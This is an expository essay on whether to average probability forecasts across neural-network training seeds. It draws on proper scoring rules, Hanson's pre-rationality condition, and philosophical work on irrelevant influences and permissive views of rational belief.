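In every row, the averaged forecast scores 0.0225 better than the mean score of the two seeds. So even if the first seed's credence is correct, the average is expected to score better than a seed picked at random. The first seed's report scores better still, but only because the calculation assumes that 0.9 is correct and so attributes all the error to the other seed. The second row instead assumes that the second seed's credence is correct and attributes all the error to the first.

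The calculation in the puzzle treats 0.75 as a fixed number, but the seed average changes from question to question and tends to be higher when the event is going to happen. In the earlier example, two calibrated seeds always forecast 0.2 or 0.8. When the first gives 0.8, the second also gives 0.8 four times in five. The event happens 87.5% of the time when both give 0.8, and half the time when the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.2. A model that gives 0.8 and has this information could follow any of four policies.

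| Policy | Report if the other seed gives 0.8 | Report if the other seed gives 0.2 | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its own forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1600 |
| Guess the average in advance | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.1636 |
| Report the actual average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1420 |
| Update on the other seed's forecast | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.1375 |

The second policy changes the report while the credence stays at 0.8. Under a strictly proper rule, this always raises the expected loss. The last two policies lower it because they use the other seed's forecast, which is evidence about the event.

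There can therefore be good reason to consult other seeds but no reason to change the model's credence before doing so. The average credence after updating is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as before.

If the model in the puzzle learns that the other seeds average 0.75 and its credence moves to 0.75, its expected loss becomes 0.1875 for reporting 0.75 and 0.21 for reporting 0.9. Both are higher than the original 0.09, but learning the average did no harm, because 0.09 was an estimate based on a credence the model no longer has.

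### Immodesty

In a 1971 paper on inductive methods, the philosopher David Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Strictly proper scoring rules make credences immodest in a strong sense, since "each probability expects itself to be best" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, 2011). Under the absolute difference, which is not proper, a credence of 0.7 is not immodest, because a report of 1 has a lower expected error when calculated from that credence.

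Joyce argued in 2009 that every legitimate measure of accuracy must have this feature. If a measure lacks it, some coherent credence gives an alternative at least as high an expected accuracy as its own, so someone who holds that credence could rationally switch to the alternative. But Joyce claimed that every coherent credence is the only rational response to some body of evidence. Switching would be irrational for someone with that evidence, which contradicts the previous step. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument and Pettigrew has defended it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

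Even if Joyce is right, immodesty is no reason to prefer one seed over another. Joyce assumes that each credence fits some possible evidence, which need not be the evidence in the training data. Under the Brier loss, any credence has the lowest expected loss when the expectation is calculated using that credence, whether it is 0.9, 0.6 or a number chosen by rolling a die. The squared-error identity that Yudkowsky called a tautology also holds for good and bad credences alike.

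### Hanson's argument about origins

Immodesty takes a credence as given. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considered how agents come to have their priors, the probabilities they start with before receiving any evidence. If two ideal Bayesians have the same evidence and still disagree, their priors must differ, and many people think such differences can be perfectly rational.

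Some origins, however, seem to discredit a prior. If you learned that your conviction that fleas sing came only from an experimenter altering your brain, you would have good reason to drop it. The standard Bayesian model can't represent this reasoning because it treats every agent's prior as common knowledge, so no agent in the model can assign a probability to having received a different prior.

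Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage, in which each possibility combines a state of the world with a list of the priors the agents receive. An agent's beliefs about these combinations form its pre-prior, *q*. For example, a pre-prior can express the belief that a child is equally likely to inherit a gene for optimism or one for pessimism.

The pre-rationality condition connects the two stages. For agent *i*, any event *E* and any list of priors,

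*q*(*E* given that the agents receive *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*).

In other words, the agent's prior should be what its pre-prior would become on learning who received which prior.

The right-hand side contains only the agent's own prior, so once the agent knows that prior, the other agents' priors give no further information about *E*. If *E* is equally likely whether the agent receives prior *P* or prior *P*′, then *P* and *P*′ must give *E* the same probability. The probability a prior gives *E* may therefore vary only with causes that are linked to whether *E* is true.

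Two astronomers with the same data could disagree, one believing that the universe is finite and the other that it is infinite. To satisfy the condition, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe really was more likely, and that this is not true of the other's prior. Genes can't justify such a belief, because Mendel's rules apply equally to everyone and have nothing to do with the size of the universe. So people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. Hanson's later blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* describes the alternative as believing that "my prior had special origins".

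Training seeds are much like Mendel's random draws. The choice of seed has no connection to whether a bill passes in parliament, so the bill's chance of passing is the same whether the seed produces a forecast of 0.6 or 0.9. The condition would require that chance to be 0.6 in one case and 0.9 in the other. The difference between the forecasts can't come from information either, because the model trains on the same data with both seeds.

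The problem remains even when the seeds are calibrated, as both are in the example with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8. The condition also requires the second seed's forecast to be irrelevant once the first is known, and these seeds clearly fail it because each forecast contains information that the other lacks.

### What should an agent that fails the condition do?

The computer engineer Wei Dai tested the condition on an imaginary AI whose only belief is about whether a coin will land heads. The programmer tosses a second, independent coin to decide whether to give the AI an "optimistic" credence of 0.6 or a "pessimistic" credence of 0.4. If the AI turns out optimistic and knows how its credence was chosen, it still believes that the first coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, whichever way the second coin fell. But the condition requires that chance to be 0.4 if the programmer builds the pessimistic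 version. Because the two coins are independent, no pre-prior can satisfy both requirements.

Hanson suggested that an agent in this position should keep its pre-prior and change its prior to match. Wei Dai replied that this would leave the optimistic AI's credence unchanged, because its pre-prior also gives 0.6. An agent that works out its pre-prior from its present beliefs will tend to confirm them.

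Wei Dai's own idea was to use the symmetry between the two possible AIs. They are so alike that each could infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would too, which is true of no other number. Under the Brier loss, the optimistic AI, with its credence of 0.6, calculates an expected loss of 0.24 for itself and 0.28 for the pessimistic AI, for a mean of 0.26. If both reported 0.5, each would have an expected loss of 0.25. The pessimistic AI, with its credence of 0.4, gets the same figures with the roles reversed. An AI that cares equally about both versions' losses should therefore move to 0.5, while one that cares only about its own should keep its original credence.

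The symmetry is essential, as another example from the same discussion shows. A lottery decides who gets to build an AI. Riana wins and builds one that gives any lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Sally, who is superstitious, would have built one that gave her own next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. It would be silly for Riana's AI to compromise at about 1 in 20. Hanson accepted that Riana's AI is not pre-rational by his definition, and said his main target was disagreement among people who all believe each other to be sane. Seeds of one recipe usually resemble that case, unless a training run has clearly failed.

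The AI researcher Abram Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with an AI that sticks to a credence set by a coin toss. But he doubts that pre-priors can explain what is wrong, because no real agent has one and it is unclear why an agent should care about being consistent with one. Hanson lets the pre-rationality condition apply after the agent has learned some background facts, such as how genetics works. Demski objects that Hanson does not say what a prior must be like for those facts to lead the agent to the right credence.

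He describes a case where this does seem to work. Cosmic rays occasionally change the beliefs stored in a robot's memory. The designers can't prevent this, but they can program the robot to repair the damage when it has evidence that a particular memory cell was hit. The robot has an undamaged state to return to, whereas a neural network doesn't, because every training run needs some initial weights and some order of the data.

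Hanson replied that he was proposing one constraint on rationality and that nobody should expect a complete procedure for becoming rational. Demski accepted this as fair for a first proposal and compared it to Nash's work on equilibrium in games, which did not explain how players would reach an equilibrium. But he added that if nobody could ever explain how to become pre-rational, that would count against the condition.

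Wei Dai also asked why the argument should apply only to beliefs. If agents must treat their priors as information about how those priors were made, perhaps they should treat their goals the same way, and then everyone ought to have the same goals. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are partly about the person who has them. Demski also finds it reasonable to average beliefs but not values, though he thinks the distinction is blurry. A forecast that a bill will pass is clearly a belief, so this objection matters less for seed averaging.

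### Credences from a die

In the comments on Demski's post, a reader called zulupineapple argued that replacing one arbitrary credence with the average of many is "a wasted motion". Suppose everyone is born with a credence in each of many statements, each set by rolling a six-sided die and dividing the result by 10. The credences range from 0.1 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.35. Why should anyone prefer 0.35 to their own roll?

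Demski answered that switching removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, so it lowers the expected squared error. The variance of a die roll is 35/12, and dividing the roll by 10 divides the variance by 100. Switching to 0.35 therefore lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.029, whatever fraction of the statements is true. The table shows the losses if half the statements are true.

| Credence | Expected Brier loss |
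|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4100 |
| 0.2 | 0.3400 |
| 0.3 | 0.2900 |
| 0.4 | 0.2600 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 |
| 0.6 | 0.2600 |
| Mean of the six rolls | 0.3017 |
| 0.35 | 0.2725 |

People who rolled 1, 2 or 3 gain more on average by switching to 0.35 than people who rolled 4, 5 or 6 lose. A credence of 0.5 would be even better, with a loss of 0.25, and it beats 0.35 whenever more than 42.5% of the statements are true. So switching does achieve something, contrary to what zulupineapple claimed, though zulupineapple was right that averaging can't turn die rolls into knowledge.

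Demski similarly argued that averaging beats doing nothing but is worse than a proper Bayesian update. Someone who finds out that a die produced their credences should discard the rolls and start from whatever else they know about the statements. He also defended averaging by claiming, citing Levinstein, that real error functions are usually convex, but Levinstein's examples of rain and house fires suggest otherwise.

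Immodesty does not prevent a switch from a credence of 0.6 to 0.35. The switch would raise the expected loss by 0.0625 if that expectation is calculated using the 0.6, but a person who learns that the 0.6 came from a die no longer has any reason to use it in the calculation.

A trained model's credence of 0.9, unlike the die roller's, comes mostly from the data and only partly from the seed. In the earlier example where seeds had a correlation of 0.9, they shared 90% of the variance in their forecasts across questions, while the die rolls share none. The die roller also knows that the average is 0.35 for every statement. With a single trained model, the seed average on a particular question is unknown, which is why hedging towards the base rate recovers so little of the gain from averaging.

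The direction of the error is also unknown. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a LessWrong page, describes an AI whose drunk programmer set an "optimism" parameter on a scale that includes −100 and +100. An AI that discovered a setting of +80 could correct for it by becoming more pessimistic about everything. Knowing that a training run used seed 17 doesn't show which way to correct, because the seed may raise the credence on one question and lower it on another.

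### Learning that one could easily have believed otherwise

Philosophers discuss a similar problem in people under the name "irrelevant influences", which are causes of a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he probably held his view because of where he had studied.

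White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, separates the causes of a belief from the grounds that might justify it. According to Vavova, White argues that a discovery like Cohen's is worrying only because it reveals something else, such as disagreement among capable people. White also resists the demand for independent proof that one's reasoning is reliable, because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs at once. On this view, the random origin of a forecast is no reason to revise it, though forecasts from other seeds could be.

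Vavova thinks that irrelevant influences can matter in their own right, but only when they are evidence of error. On her view, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. People don't have to revise a belief merely because they can't prove that they are reliable.

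In Vavova's main example, you read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to bias half of the participants towards this conclusion, and that they can't say which half you were in. You should now be less confident, and you can't justify staying confident by arguing that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the half that wasn't biased.

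With a few more assumptions, we can calculate how much less confident to be. Suppose unbiased readers are calibrated and reach 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, while biased readers reach 0.9 whatever the truth and are right half the time. Two thirds of the people at 0.9 are then biased, and the statement is true for only 63% of everyone at 0.9. A calibration test would show this without identifying the biased readers. If a model's forecasts of 0.9 come true 90% of the time, that rate already reflects the effect of its seed, and Vavova's principle gives no reason to revise.

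The situation changes when another seed's forecast is available. Conciliatory views of disagreement hold that when an equally capable and well-informed person disagrees with you, you should move towards that person's opinion. If you set aside the disputed reasoning, you have no reason to think that you are the one who is right. Seeds are more evenly matched than most people, because they share their architecture and data and often have almost the same overall loss. A developer whose seeds give 0.6 and 0.9 therefore has good reason to start from their average, 0.75. A common objection is that conciliatory views would leave people without opinions on anything controversial. This objection has less force here, because 0.75 is still a definite forecast.

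Permissive views allow more than one rational response to the same evidence. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that two people can have different standards for weighing evidence without either being irrational. Suppose someone who grew up in a religious community believes in God, then learns that they would have become an atheist on the same evidence if they had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield argues that if both responses are rational, this discovery does not require the person to become much less confident.

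The argument depends on whether people should revise a belief because it is likely to be irrational or because it is likely to be false. Schoenfield holds that people should reduce their confidence when, setting aside their reasoning on the question, they think their belief is likely to be irrational. A similar rule for beliefs that are likely to be false would be too strong. A perfectly rational person might think about whether God exists while alone in a cave, with no outside influences. If the evidence permits both answers, this person has no reason, before starting to think, to expect to reach the true one. The stronger rule would require them to give up any answer they reached, so there could be no permissive cases.

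Schoenfield also says people should refuse a pill that would randomly give them different but equally rational standards, but needn't worry if they find out they have already taken one. By their present standards, taking the pill would make them less likely to believe the truth. If they took it long ago, their present standards are the ones it gave them. Similarly, in the puzzle of 0.9 and 0.75, a developer has reason before training to prefer the seed average to a random seed, but after training, the model's own report has the best expected score by its own credence.

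Vavova replies that a permissive view does not justify keeping every belief, because an irrelevant influence can also make people violate their own standards. Schoenfield thinks this may have happened to Cohen, since a view someone picks up as late as graduate school may conflict with the rest of their beliefs. A developer can check a model for some such conflicts without other seeds, for example by testing whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

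A scoring rule measures how close a forecast is to the truth, even though permissive views may show that 0.6 and 0.9 are both reasonable. Schoenfield accepts that in a permissive case, people have no independent reason to expect their own answer to be the true one. A developer choosing between a random seed and the average can judge only from that independent standpoint, so the average, which is the conciliatory answer, is the better guide when both forecasts are available.

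### Three verdicts on a single-seed credence

Suppose the developer has only one model, and it gives a credence of 0.9. One option is to keep 0.9 as the best available estimate. This requires a strictly proper loss, evidence that the model's forecasts of 0.9 on similar questions come true about 90% of the time, and no information about what other seeds would give on this question. Any other fixed report then has a higher expected loss. Keeping 0.9 also requires rejecting Hanson's condition, or at least denying that it applies to an agent that cannot satisfy it.

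The developer could also keep the credence but report how much it depends on the seed. This is possible only if someone has trained several seeds of the same or a similar recipe and measured how much they disagree, since resampling one model can't show the variation between seeds. The people who use the forecast must also be able to act on the information. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, similarly argues that in what Yarandi calls gray cases, learning about an irrelevant factor does not justify a person in giving up a belief, but still causes worry and provides a practical reason to respond.

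Reporting the dependence doesn't change the Brier loss, but it can show whether another seed is worth consulting. Suppose, as before, that each seed forecasts 0.2 or 0.8, and that a user should act if the event's probability is above 0.6. On Levinstein's scale, acting when the event doesn't happen gives a loss of 0.6, and failing to act when it does gives a loss of 0.4. With a single forecast of 0.8, the user acts and has an expected loss of 0.12. If the user sees the second seed's forecast before deciding, they act only if it is also 0.8, which lowers the expected loss by 0.02, to 0.10. If the two seeds always agreed, seeing the second forecast wouldn't lower the expected loss.

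The third option is to revise the credence, which requires evidence that it is wrong in a particular direction. Measured overconfidence, which is common in chat models, and forecasts from other seeds on the same question both count as such evidence. If the credence turns out to be unrelated to the truth, as with the die, the developer should discard it and use the base rate. Knowing only that another seed would have given a different answer is not enough to justify a revision. Even if we accept Hanson's condition, it does not determine a lone model's new credence. Reporting the model's best guess of the seed average, the obvious candidate, raises the expected loss if the seed is calibrated.
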